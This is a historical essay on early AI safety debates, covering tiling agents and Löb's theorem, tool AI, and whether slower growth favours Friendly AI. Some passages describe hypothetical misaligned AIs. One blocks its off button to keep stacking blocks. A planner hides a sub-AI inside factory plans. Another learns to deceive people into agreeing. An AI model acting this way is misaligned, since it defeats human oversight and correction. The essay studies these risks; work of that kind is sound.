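3. Whenever T proves something, it can also prove that it does, so □L → □□L.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □L → □S.
5. Now add what the parent needs, □S → S. Together with step 4 it gives □L → S.
6. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
7. T can therefore prove □L.
8. Steps 5 and 7 give S.

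The argument works for any sentence S, including "it is safe to set fire to the laboratory". If the parent can prove in T that a proof of this sentence would imply that it is true, then it can prove the sentence. A parent that trusted T about every action its successor might take could therefore prove every action safe, and the rule meant to make it careful would permit any action.

A parent agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic. Let T+1 be T with the extra assumption that whatever T proves is true, and let T+2 make the same assumption about T+1. An agent that reasons in T+2 can approve a successor that reasons in T+1, which can approve one that reasons in T. An agent that starts at T+100 can therefore have a hundred generations of descendants. Starting at an infinite level still allows only finitely many generations, because each successor must be at a lower level than its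 parent and every descending sequence of levels is finite.

Each generation is also worse at mathematics. *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* illustrates this with a game in which a player cuts the heads off a hydra that keeps growing new ones. Every strategy eventually wins. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. The general proof becomes possible in a logic that adds the assumption that whatever ordinary arithmetic proves is true. An AI that improved itself in this way would give up such knowledge with every improvement.

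Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways round the obstacle. One uses an infinite series of logics. The *n*th logic treats whatever the next one proves as true, provided that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. An agent can check this condition for any particular number but cannot prove it for all of them, so it cannot trust itself. The drawback is that the agent concludes that set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes.

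The other construction gives the agent a number *k* about which it knows nothing. Its trust holds while *k* is above zero, and *k* falls by one with each generation. People outside the system can show that *k* may be arbitrarily large, so the line of successors can be arbitrarily long. It is unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe in such a number. Nobody proposed either construction as a design for a real AI, but the two constructions showed that equal strength and trust are not entirely incompatible.

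Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggested a more practical restriction, either letting the second agent think but not act, or letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its own code. Either option makes the logic easier but removes some of the freedom that made the problem interesting.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

The November 2012 workshop had also produced a different approach. It started from a theorem, published by Alfred Tarski in 1936, that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, someone could write a sentence that is true exactly when it is false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a "loophole" in the theorem, found by Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Probabilistic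 Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits Christiano with the original idea of replacing truth with probability.

Let P be a function that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P itself. The four required that if P(S) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. In symbols, a < P(S) < b implies P(a < P(S) < b) = 1.

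To see why this avoids the paradox, let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.3".

- If P(G) were below 0.3, P would be certain of that. But that is G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 0.3, P would be certain that G was false, so P(G) would be 0.
- The only value left is exactly 0.3.

If P(G) is 0.3, P must be certain that P(G) lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it need not be certain which side of 0.3 the value falls on. It gives "P(G) is less than 0.3" a probability of 0.3, as it should, without contradiction. Such a reasoner knows its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly.

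The proof shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. MIRI's later paper *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities. Neither result by itself gives an agent a way to decide when to trust a successor.

If an AI has an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting its goal each time it rewrites itself, the goal has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. To keep these risks from accumulating, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to reason probabilistically about the world but to require something close to proof before changing itself.

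Later work suggests that the obstacle mattered most for agents that require proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes Christiano's idea of a heuristic estimator, a program that revises its estimates when it meets new arguments. According to the paper, Löb's theorem does not seem to stop such a program from trusting itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself, and offered two that do not. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Armstrong had not shown that such agents would tile, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport could sketch only basic results.

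### A problem chosen because it was clear

At the October meeting Yudkowsky had to explain more than once that he did not think the Löbian obstacle was a big obstacle to AI. It might have a simple solution that everyone had missed, he thought, or might never arise in the theory people eventually used. He valued it as a way to start studying how a mind can reason about itself, and because it was one of the very few problems he had found that were "crisp" enough for other people to work on.

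Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had still thought he meant that it was a minor obstacle they would have to overcome. Others probably made the same mistake, since a charity that warns of human extinction seems to be saying that any theorem it publishes will help to prevent it. The choice was sensible as practice and as a way of meeting mathematicians, but it risked attracting people who liked logic when the problems that mattered needed other skills. Steinhardt raised this at the meeting, saying he was not sure mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

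He was much more excited about how an AI could learn what somebody wants. In this problem, the AI has unlimited computing power but has to find out what goal it is supposed to pursue. Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was worth stating, and added the condition that the AI must have no incentive to rewrite people's brains to make their wishes easier to satisfy. But he estimated that learning the right goal was about a tenth of the work, and that the rest was building an AI that would keep its goal as it improved itself.

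Yudkowsky offered another problem that sounds easy, designing an AI that pursues a goal and does not mind if people switch it off. Steinhardt replied that a programmer could require the program to stop whenever a certain input changed from zero to one. Yudkowsky answered that this was only a fact about how the machine worked, and that an AI stacking red blocks would still put its hand in front of the off button, because being switched off would mean fewer stacked blocks. Steinhardt accepted that this version was hard, but thought people should first work out how an AI could reason sensibly about being part of its environment.

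### Tool AI

Karnofsky had been arguing with the Singularity Institute for longer than the other two. Open Philanthropy records that GiveWell spoke to the Institute as early as February 2011, partly because GiveWell's audience was interested in it. In his May 2012 critique, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", he wrote, among other things, that the Institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool.

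Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky suggested that an AGI could work the same way. It would calculate which actions best served some purpose and show people its reasoning and the likely results, but it would not take those actions itself. Most software already works like this, and he thought it might be much safer than giving an AGI a goal and letting it act. He later insisted that he had offered the idea as an area the Institute ought to have considered, not as a finished design.

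By October 2013 the argument had turned to timing. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that people had almost no chance of solving it with pure theory. He thought they should wait for more advanced tools, which would make the work easier by orders of magnitude and give them something real to experiment on. Yudkowsky replied that by then AI might be advancing too fast to leave time for research, and that nobody knew how to make an AI that was both very helpful with such problems and safe.

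In the safety margin model, Karnofsky's plan to wait for AI tools works only if the tools speed up safety research more than capabilities research, or if developers slow down when the tools arrive. In the earlier example, AGI is 30 years away, and one safety researcher needs 40 years to finish the theory. Suppose that good AI tools arrive in year 25 and make safety research ten times faster. The researcher can then do 50 years' work in the remaining five years, so nobody needs to start early. But if the tools also make capabilities research ten times faster, AGI arrives six months after the tools do. A researcher who waited will then have done five of the 40 years' work, compared with 30 for one who started at once.

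Yudkowsky also doubted that an advanced tool would stay a tool. He argued that a system that can plan well enough to design an aeroplane is already searching for ways to achieve things, and that people would soon ask it to design parts of its successor. He imagined people asking it for plans for a factory that makes proteins to cure malaria. The plans work, but they also include a small AI, labelled as something like an efficiency enhancer, that will pursue the same aim by its own methods. The users cannot follow such a complicated plan, but they want to cure malaria, so they build it.

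Amodei thought that people would notice, because they could ask the system to predict the long-run outcome with and without the extra component, and the two predictions would differ enormously. Yudkowsky answered that somebody might have restricted the system to one-year predictions, believing that this would make it safer. Steinhardt found the objection strange, and it is a weak answer to Amodei, who had proposed no such restriction. Yudkowsky's better, more general point was that a powerful planner will find many ways to reach its goal, and a safeguard against one of them does not block the others.

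Yudkowsky was less dismissive than the critics had expected of a system that only answers questions and has no goals. He thought people could build one, but that it would take fifty years longer than a Friendly AI, because an AI without goals could not help to design itself. Amodei said this was new to him, as he had thought Yudkowsky considered the idea incoherent or unsafe, not just slow to build.

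### Proof, testing and transparency

Steinhardt and Amodei also doubted that people must build safety into an AI from the start. Steinhardt described a sliding scale on which the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in an AI's development its makers can apply the results. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work, but someone has to persuade the makers early. This gives a charity with little influence over AI companies a good reason to prefer methods that makers can apply late in development.

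Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would give a Friendly AI a vision system that a company like Google might train statistically, without anyone fully understanding it. Yudkowsky said he basically would, as long as the system only formed beliefs and did not make decisions. He wanted rigour mainly where the AI chose its actions or changed its own code. He also agreed that formal logic was a bad way to describe the outside world, and wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning instead. This partly answers the objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent's proofs about its environment rest on assumed probabilities, and so are no more reliable than statistics. The book also argues that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. This point is harder to answer, because an AI built by such methods might have no core that anyone could prove anything about.

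The larger dispute was about what people can learn by testing. Yudkowsky described an AI that has made people happy in each of its last 10,000 trials. Its goal is to produce smiles, and so far making people happy has been the only way to get them. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it fills the universe with them. He trusted statistics when the next case resembles the earlier ones, as with repeated draws from the same barrel, but he did not think a superintelligence would resemble the earlier cases in this way.

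Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausibly crude, because an AI that could not tell happiness from a smile would not understand the world well enough to become dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could tell them apart, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. Steinhardt's better argument was that the world changes all the time, so an AI whose behaviour failed in new circumstances would stop working long before it became superintelligent, and developers would have to fix the problem to have a working product.

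Yudkowsky answered that this pressure works on beliefs but not on values. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards will soon notice its mistake. But if a tenth of its goals are wrong, no observation will reveal the error, and it will keep pursuing the wrong goals competently. This is a strong reason to expect commercial AI to become capable without becoming safe. It applies less to an AI that learns its goals by studying what people want, because part of the question about values then becomes a question about facts, and observation can reveal mistakes about facts.

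Steinhardt argued that an AI would need an idea of what people want just to predict them. Yudkowsky thought it would learn what makes people say yes, which includes deceiving them. For example, people generally hate losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. An AI built to make paperclips would find this useful to know, but would have no reason to work out what people would choose without this bias. MIRI's published summary of the disagreements (2014) uses the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state whose family fought in court over whether to let her die. The three critics thought an AI would learn to distinguish whether she was still a person just by learning to predict the world, and Yudkowsky disagreed. Steinhardt conceded that even if an AI had the right concept, nothing would connect it to the AI's actions. Making that connection remained to be done,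 and it is close to the problem he most wanted people to study.

Amodei suggested that the central question was transparency, or how well people can see what is going on inside an AI. Yudkowsky agreed that transparency would be the reason if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected. But he thought developers look for methods that work before trying to understand them, and use them even if they fail to understand them. Steinhardt thought making a system work and understanding it went together, because programmers have to understand a system to debug it. When Yudkowsky said that neural networks had lost out to more transparent methods, Steinhardt replied that neural networks were attracting more interest than any other method.

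While helping Bostrom with a chapter on machine ethics, Yudkowsky had invented the example of a bank whose opaque program rejects black applicants without seeing their race, because it has found something that correlates with race. Something similar later happened, which supports his claim that companies use systems they do not understand. But people found the fault and could correct it, as his critics expected would happen with more advanced systems too.

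### Who should do the work

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too big for a team that Yudkowsky had picked and trained, and that it needed a field of brilliant academics, like string theory. He believed academics mostly lacked the habit of choosing problems for their importance, but would do good work if MIRI could interest them for any other reason. Yudkowsky said he had seen people propose ideas for Friendly AI without asking how those ideas could fail, a question any computer security expert would ask. Karnofsky replied that people do this with subjects they don't take seriously. Amodei added that Yudkowsky's evidence was circular if it all came from a field whose standards he had set himself.

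The critics were probably right that the poor quality of early proposals was weak evidence of what a real field would produce, since few people do careful work on a problem before anyone will pay or respect them for it. But Yudkowsky was drawing on experience. He said that much of his strategy came from the nanotechnologists of the Foresight Institute, who had tried to win over academics and failed. He also expected governments to understand biotechnology but not nanotechnology, and AI least of all. Karnofsky thought it was not that hard to get powerful people to take a dangerous technology seriously. They also disagreed about whether it was safe to do the research in public.

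They also disagreed about presentation. Amodei thought academics would formalise a problem themselves if MIRI just explained in English why it mattered. Yudkowsky thought he had to do at least half the work before he could hand a problem to anyone. In January 2014, according to notes published by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt advised Muehlhauser to talk about unacceptable software errors in systems that people increasingly rely on. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but not everyone had found that framing exciting.

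### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, accepted far more of Yudkowsky's view than Karnofsky did but still thought the plan was wrong. In essays and comments on LessWrong from 2011 onwards, he argued that a small team was unlikely to finish a Friendly AI before somebody else built an unfriendly one. The team had to solve extra problems, some of them philosophical, and Dai saw no way for even a very clever team to become confident in new philosophical ideas in a short time.

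Muehlhauser largely agreed about the odds, calling the chances that a non-profit would build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI "pretty slim". He did not think MIRI's value lay in that possibility. But he asked whether Dai would not prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40.

Dai was not sure that he would. An almost Friendly AI might be worse than one indifferent to people. The paperclip maker kills everyone, but an AI that wants conscious beings to exist and is wrong about what is good for them might keep enormous numbers of them alive in misery. Muehlhauser said that an earlier discussion had persuaded him of this. The important question was how much an attempt at Friendly AI would raise the chance of such an outcome.

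In an example with invented numbers, a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a future of vast suffering −5. Extinction is certain if nobody attempts Friendly AI, and an attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success. If the attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of producing the suffering, its expected value is 0.3 − 0.25, or 0.05, and it is barely worth making. At 7 per cent the value is −0.05. The decision therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points, which nobody can measure, and an even smaller difference would change the answer for anyone who thinks the suffering is worse than −5.

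Dai wanted MIRI to spend much more on strategy. He liked the idea of training safety experts to work in many AI projects, and of pushing for regulation. He also suggested research on what to do if people had to deploy an AI that was not quite Friendly to prevent something worse. Muehlhauser was glad that Shulman and FHI did some of this research, but said that new strategic insights took a lot of work to produce. He pointed out that Bostrom's book had taken years and might contain none that were new to insiders. Dai replied that he found it fairly easy to write such things himself. When Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had probably already thought of most of Dai's points, Dai asked whether it wasn't crazy that they had never written them down.

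Dai had the stronger argument in this exchange. If the best strategic thinking existed only in a few people's heads, outsiders could not check it, including the reasoning behind the decision to do mathematics. Learning about strategy was one of MIRI's reasons for holding workshops, so Dai asked what it had learned from them so far. Muehlhauser answered that it had learned very little because they had only just begun. Dai also feared that the mathematics would help people build unfriendly AI.

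In June 2014, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* declared that MIRI had tested and validated its new focus and should now expand. MIRI's workshops had produced results, and researchers who heard about the problem were asking what they and their students could do about it. This showed that MIRI could find mathematicians and give them something to prove, which had been in some doubt in 2012. MIRI had no comparable evidence that the results would apply to a real AGI. By then it was writing a technical agenda for the researchers who had asked. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the agenda was based on the belief that theoretical research done at the time would make it easier to design safe systems later. Karnofsky doubted this.

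## Whether slower progress overall would help, 2013–2015

Muehlhauser had already agreed that, on the Institute's reasoning, people should not speed up AI in general. In June 2013, Yudkowsky (2013) asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether the same was true of the whole economy. (FAI stands for Friendly AI.) He compared worlds where output grows by 4 per cent a year (doubling in about 18 years) with worlds where it grows by 1 per cent (doubling in about 70). He guessed that the slow worlds were more likely to survive. He disliked this conclusion. He had grown up believing that growth explained most of the difference between modern life and the Middle Ages, and he thought this belief would still be a good guide if it were not for AI.

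### Work that has to wait its turn

Yudkowsky believed that Friendly AI depended on a long chain of insights that people had to reach in order. If a theory takes twenty such steps, and each step takes a good mathematician two years, one mathematician needs forty years and a hundred mathematicians need almost as long. He expected that builders of careless AGI projects could have a hundred teams work on a hundred parts at once, cobble the parts together, and use computing power to make up for what they did not understand. Economic growth pays for more teams and more computers, so it would help the careless projects more.

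Yudkowsky acknowledged that a richer world would also have more donors and geniuses for safety work. But he thought it would have more of both for AGI too, where extra people were more useful. He preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

Extra time is not enough by itself. In the safety margin model, AGI is 30 years away and the theory is 40 years away, so AGI comes first and the margin is −10 years. If a long recession halves the rate of both capabilities and safety research, AGI takes 60 years and the theory takes 80, so the margin worsens to −20 years. But suppose capabilities research falls to half its old rate while safety research falls only to 80%, because safety research depends more on new insights than on extra money. Then AGI takes 60 years, the theory takes 50, and the margin is +10 years. With capabilities research halved, safety research must keep more than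 two thirds of its old rate for the theory to be ready in time.

### What Yudkowsky recommended

Yudkowsky did not recommend slowing the world economy. In a note added to the post, he wrote that an attempt would probably have very little effect and that many ways of trying were risky. He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to increase growth. He had ideas for raising a country's growth, such as a network of self-driving electric cars, and had considered publishing them under the title "The Nice Things We Can't Have". He hesitated because he disliked trying anything that would leave everyone worse off if it succeeded, even if it was almost certain to fail. By contrast, in 1999 he had wanted to recruit a whole industry to get AI sooner.

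When a reader asked, probably as a joke, whether Earths with dumber politicians would also have a better chance, Yudkowsky replied that they would if the politicians only cut science funding and made no other new mistakes. But he worried that dumber politicians could make things worse in ways he had not imagined. He also told readers he was relieved that the speed of individual processors was growing more slowly than before, and he was much more confident that this slowdown was good news than that a recession was. He could imagine thousands of people working usefully on Friendly AI in a secret project run by a government that understood the danger, but he usually considered that politically impossible.

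Yudkowsky may not have kept to this view. In *If tech progress might be bad, what should we tell people about it?*, an online discussion from early 2016, a commenter noted that he had recently published advice to central banks on how to speed up growth, and was unsure whether he had changed his mind. Someone suggested in reply that he did not expect the banks to listen. In 2013, though, even a tiny chance of success had made him hesitate.

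### Does growth favour capabilities research?

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, thought Yudkowsky had the effect backwards. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013), she argued that if output grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, which helps with long chains of thought. Self-driving cars, for example, would give researchers back the hours they spend in traffic. Someone who gets six useful hours out of a day instead of five can finish twelve years' work in ten, with less need to hand it over to a beginner.

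Christiano thought Grace was right. Yudkowsky was puzzled and began to wonder whether they were all talking about different things, which they probably were. Grace assumed that the number of AI researchers would stay about the same, whereas Yudkowsky expected a richer world to have more of them. Growth can save researchers' time or pay for more researchers, and companies that expect large profits from AI will probably hire more. Grace's argument is stronger for fields that nobody makes money from, such as AI safety in 2013.

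Another commenter, owencb, questioned whether safety research would suffer less than capabilities research in a poorer world. Work on AI has short-term economic benefits, so it would find funding anyway, while safety research is more like a luxury that people pay for when they are prosperous. If a recession halved capabilities research but cut safety research to 40% of its old rate, the theory would take 100 years and AGI would take 60, a margin of −40 years. Nobody in the discussion had figures for how either field's funding responds to growth, so the serial argument supports only a guess about the direction of the effect.

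Wei Dai gave a reason to prefer slow growth that did not depend on serial work. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and people do ten units a year on the first and one on the second. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both kinds of work grow by 5 per cent a year, it arrives in about 35. Safety researchers have done 100 of their 2,000 units by then in either case, but the world without growth has about 65 more years in which something might change the balance.

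Yudkowsky added that the most likely source of such a change was the effective altruism movement, which was growing faster than the economy. According to owencb, this was perhaps the strongest single argument that economic growth was bad, but it also depended on how much the economy affected the movement's growth, which was unknown. Delay is very valuable if the movement grows at the same pace whatever the economy does, but it achieves nothing if a recession slows the movement in proportion.

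Growth is also a poor measure of how fast AI advances. One reader pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy but speed up research on military technology. Yudkowsky agreed that research was such a small part of the economy that almost any other influence could outweigh the effect of growth. Slower growth would also give safety researchers little extra time if computing kept advancing, as another reader observed it had during the "Great Stagnation", the economist Tyler Cowen's name for decades of disappointing growth in rich countries.

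### Too small to matter

Christiano's main objection in the discussion of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* was about the size of the effect. He listed five claims that he thought Yudkowsky's argument depended on.

1. Whether people build a Friendly AI or an unfriendly one matters more than anything else to the future.
2. They will do so quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
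3. The outcome depends mainly on whether there is a theory of stable goals.
4. That theory is difficult, compared with work on unfriendly AI, mainly because of its serial depth.
5. One per cent more economic activity this year has a noticeable effect on how far people do AI research in parallel.

He could not see how anyone could give any of these more than an even chance, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1 per cent. He guessed that, even if they were all true, a year with 1 per cent more output would make the future 0.002 per cent worse. That makes the expected harm about 0.00002 per cent. He thought the benefit from a lower risk of war was several orders of magnitude larger.

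Yudkowsky replied that people can make any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even one that has already happened, such as a moon landing. He considered the second claim irrelevant and treated the third and fourth as one. He gave odds of at least five to one on the first claim, two to one on the combined claim and ten to one on the last. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives the argument at least a 50 per cent chance of being right.

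Agreement on the probability, which Yudkowsky put at 50 per cent and Christiano at less than 1 per cent, would not have settled the question. Yudkowsky's probability and Christiano's estimate of the damage give an expected harm of 0.001 per cent. If the benefit from fewer wars is a thousand times Christiano's original figure for the harm, it is 0.02 per cent, still twenty times the 0.001 per cent harm.

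Christiano expected this benefit because growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, but speeds up wars and accidents less. Suppose the chance of a major war is 1 per cent a year however fast the economy grows. The chance of a war before AGI arrives is then 26 per cent if AGI is 30 years away, and 45 per cent if it is 60 years away. Christiano thought people at war would be more willing to run an unsafe AI.

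Yudkowsky wanted a concrete story of how this would outweigh the lost years of research. He asked whether the world would be better or worse prepared for AI if it had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. It might have been through fewer wars, but people would have had ten fewer years to think. He and Christiano also disagreed about whether a single project's AI would get far ahead of all the others. Christiano thought this unlikely, and if he was right, the general competence of governments and companies would matter more. Yudkowsky kept his conclusion, but the discussion made him and Dai doubt something that had seemed obvious to them.

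### Bostrom's principle in 2014

Bostrom restated his principle in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He now singled out technologies that raise or reduce existential risk, and called for slowing the "development" of dangerous technologies, not just their "implementation".

Bostrom replaced his earlier claim, that nobody can prevent a lucrative technology, with the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture also covers technologies with no commercial value, but it sets no date. Bostrom used this to answer the common objection that cutting funding for a dangerous field is futile because somebody else will do the work. He noted that people rarely call it futile to increase a field's funding. If more money brings a discovery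 forward, less money should delay it, perhaps long enough for a defence to arrive first.

To decide whether general progress should be faster, Bostrom imagined a lever that changes the pace of technology and other large-scale developments while everyday life goes on as usual. What he called state risks, such as asteroids and war between nuclear powers, last as long as people remain in a certain condition, so moving faster towards a safer condition reduces them. A step risk comes from a particular transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. Hurrying does not reduce it in the same way, just as running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

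Christiano's point about war concerns a state risk, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about a step risk. Bostrom agreed more with Yudkowsky. He thought an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely if technology stayed as it was, so a ten-year delay would add little state risk, while ten more years of preparation might make the transition much safer. This is reasonable if preparation continues during the delay. A slowdown that halves the pace of safety research along with everything else adds state risk without making the theory any more likely to be ready in time.

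Bostrom also saw that different kinds of acceleration could have different effects. Making people more intelligent would bring superintelligence closer, but it might still help with what he called the control problem, or how to control what a superintelligence does. Foresight matters more for this problem than in most fields because there may be no second try. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2013 that smarter researchers would help Friendly AI more than unfriendly AI. Faster computers looked much worse to Bostrom, for the reasons Yudkowsky had already given.

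Bostrom added that some technologies are coupled, meaning that developing one strongly tends to lead to another. The first may be a necessary step toward the second, or may make it an obvious next step. Hastening a good technology can therefore do harm. Research on whole brain emulation, for example, might produce brain-inspired AI instead. Suppose a technology would lower the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, but has a 30 per cent chance of leading to another that raises the risk by ten. On average, developing the first would raise the risk by one point. A funder applying the principle therefore has to forecast which other technologies a technology will lead to, as well as its direct effects.

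Bostrom had partly changed his mind about whether AI should come early. He still thought, as in 2002, that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. But he now recognised that the case for haste assumes superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. He expected the danger to fall considerably over several decades, partly because researchers had only recently recognised the control problem and most of their best ideas for solving it dated from the previous decade or so.

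This repairs the main weakness of the 2002 argument by separating the order of the technologies from their dates. If people slowed both technologies, superintelligence could still come first, and they would have decades to prepare for it. But slowing both is harder than slowing one, and people who could slow only one would have to choose between the right order and more time. Bostrom also conceded that those who care only about people already alive have more reason to hurry, because nearly all of those people will otherwise die within a century.

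### Progress and the distant future

In *On progress and prosperity* (October 2014), Christiano argued for differential progress on grounds that he said did not depend on AI and that he could have given just as well in 1500. He was answering an argument he heard from academics, engineers and philanthropists, that progress has made life much better, so contributing to it must be very valuable. He accepted this for people living in the next century, and perhaps the next five centuries. But he cared about everyone who will ever live, and progress cannot continue at anything like its present pace for most of the future. An economy that grew by 1 per cent a year for 10,000 years would become about 10⁴³ times as large. Progress must nearly stop long before then, and people born afterwards will gain very little from its having started sooner.

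Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. Life in the nineteenth century would have been much better, but later events would have been the same, just a hundred years earlier. Faster progress helps people solve their problems sooner, but it also brings new problems sooner, since people now create nearly all the dangers that could permanently change their future. He therefore thought the overall speed of progress mattered less than whether people learned to solve problems faster than they learned to create them. He estimated that differential intellectual progress was about ten times as important as intellectual progress in general. He later guessed that, on average, progress in the social sciences was good by this standard and progress in the hard sciences was bad.

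A reader pointed out that some dangers, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and contact with aliens, could arrive in any year whether or not people are ready. Christiano put their combined risk at less than 0.01 per cent a year. The reader replied that even this adds up to about 10 per cent over a thousand years. That is correct, but speeding up progress by one year removes only about one year's share of the risk. If an extra year of preparation lowered the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point, the reduction would be at least ten times as large.

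Christiano still did not share Yudkowsky's view. In 2013 he had argued that growth was probably good on balance, and in 2014 he still thought it had a modest positive effect on the long run. He found it painful to argue that the effect was only modest, because he believed that society greatly undervalues economic progress and that plans which slowed it substantially would hurt people alive today, along with their children and grandchildren.

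### A shared interest

Christiano hoped for a good long future, but some people care most about reducing suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), Brian Tomasik argued that they too should favour putting wisdom ahead of raw technological power. An AI's computations might involve suffering, and if the arms race over AI eased, developers could take fewer risks and would have more time to plan how to avoid that suffering. Tomasik named MIRI's work as one important way to help and suggested broader ones, including advances in philosophy, a more cosmopolitan outlook and better institutions.

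"Positive-sum" means that everyone can gain. Suppose two groups with different values race to build an AGI. Each has an equal chance of winning, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that gives neither what it wants. Each can expect 40 per cent of what it wants. If they slow down, cut the chance of disaster to 10 per cent and agree on a future that gives each 70 per cent of what it wants, each can expect 63 per cent, even if they still disagree about ethics.

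They do have to agree that the disaster is bad. Someone who prefers an empty universe to one with a great deal of suffering may not count human extinction as a loss, and may fear MIRI's partial success more than its failure, for the reason Dai gave. Tomasik included a section on when such changes are really positive-sum.

Tomasik was less sure than Yudkowsky about economic growth. He listed growth, education and faster technology among things with unclear overall effects, but computer hardware among those that are probably bad to accelerate. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had already reached the same view of hardware. The case against speeding up hardware needs fewer assumptions than the case against growth, because hardware directly helps people build an AGI and much less of it goes to improving schools or preventing wars.

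### Whether delay also delays the solution

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thought that slowing AI would defeat its own purpose by delaying a solution to the control problem. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepted that nobody could yet solve that problem, but distinguished problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they cannot. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Engineers could not yet build a battery good for 600, but they had every reason to expect one. People have no such reason to expect time travel, so nobody should start building cages for live tyrannosaurs in the hope that someone will invent it. Agar thought the control problem was like the battery problem, and he expected the solution to come from progress in AI.

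Agar's main reason was that machines would learn to act in the world gradually. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expected the first machines with plans of their own to be similarly clumsy. If a computer built to study the causes of cancer began trying to give people the disease, it would need to predict how they would react when it suddenly recommended tobacco and sunbeds. Its makers would notice and rewrite the program, as parents correct a child, but with better access to its mind. He also expected machines to restrain one another as they improved.

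Like Goertzel's plan for experiments with early AGI systems, this depends on bad goals becoming apparent while the machines are still weak, as a bad battery becomes apparent when the car stops. People may also be right to expect a solution eventually and still not have it when they need it. A driver in 2016 could confidently expect that someone would build a 600-kilometre battery, but would still have been foolish to set out across 600 kilometres of desert without one.

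Even if Agar is right about where the solution will come from, some delay could help. Suppose that 30 of the 40 units of safety work require clumsy but real AI agents to study, and that these appear when capabilities research is four fifths done. In the original example that happens in year 24, six years before AGI, and finishing the 30 units by then would take five researchers. If capabilities research slows to half its rate in year 24, AGI is twelve years away instead of six, and two and a half researchers would be enough. Slowing down before year 24 would only postpone this part of the work. Agar's premise is therefore a good argument against an early slowdown, but it supports a later one, when there are systems worth studying and not much time left.

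Agar also argued that the benefits of AI justified a small risk of extinction, just as the benefits of jogging justify a slightly higher risk of a heart attack that morning. He hoped, for example, that machine learning would find patterns in cancer too complex for people to see. But joggers accept the risk for themselves, while most of those whom human extinction would affect have not accepted it. The comparison also works only if the risk is very small. Agar inferred that it was from his forecast of gradual progress, but he did not estimate it.

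## The fear that safety research would speed up AI, 2001–2021

If extra years before AGI are valuable, safety researchers have to consider whether their own work shortens that time. Capabilities spillover occurs when work or advocacy meant to improve safety speeds up capabilities research. Somebody can use an idea from safety research to build a more capable AI, or a warning about AGI can convince somebody that AGI is possible and worth building.

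### Most of Friendly AI is AI

Karnofsky's wish to make Friendly AI an academic field raised this problem late in the October 2013 meeting. In the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser suggested that the two sides disagreed less about involving academics than about whether most of the work could be public. He thought it might need better security, because knowledge about Friendly AI can be used to build an AGI, "and somebody will do that". Yudkowsky gave a further reason, which was his estimate that goals were a tenth of the work and the rest was building the AI to an unusually rigorous standard.

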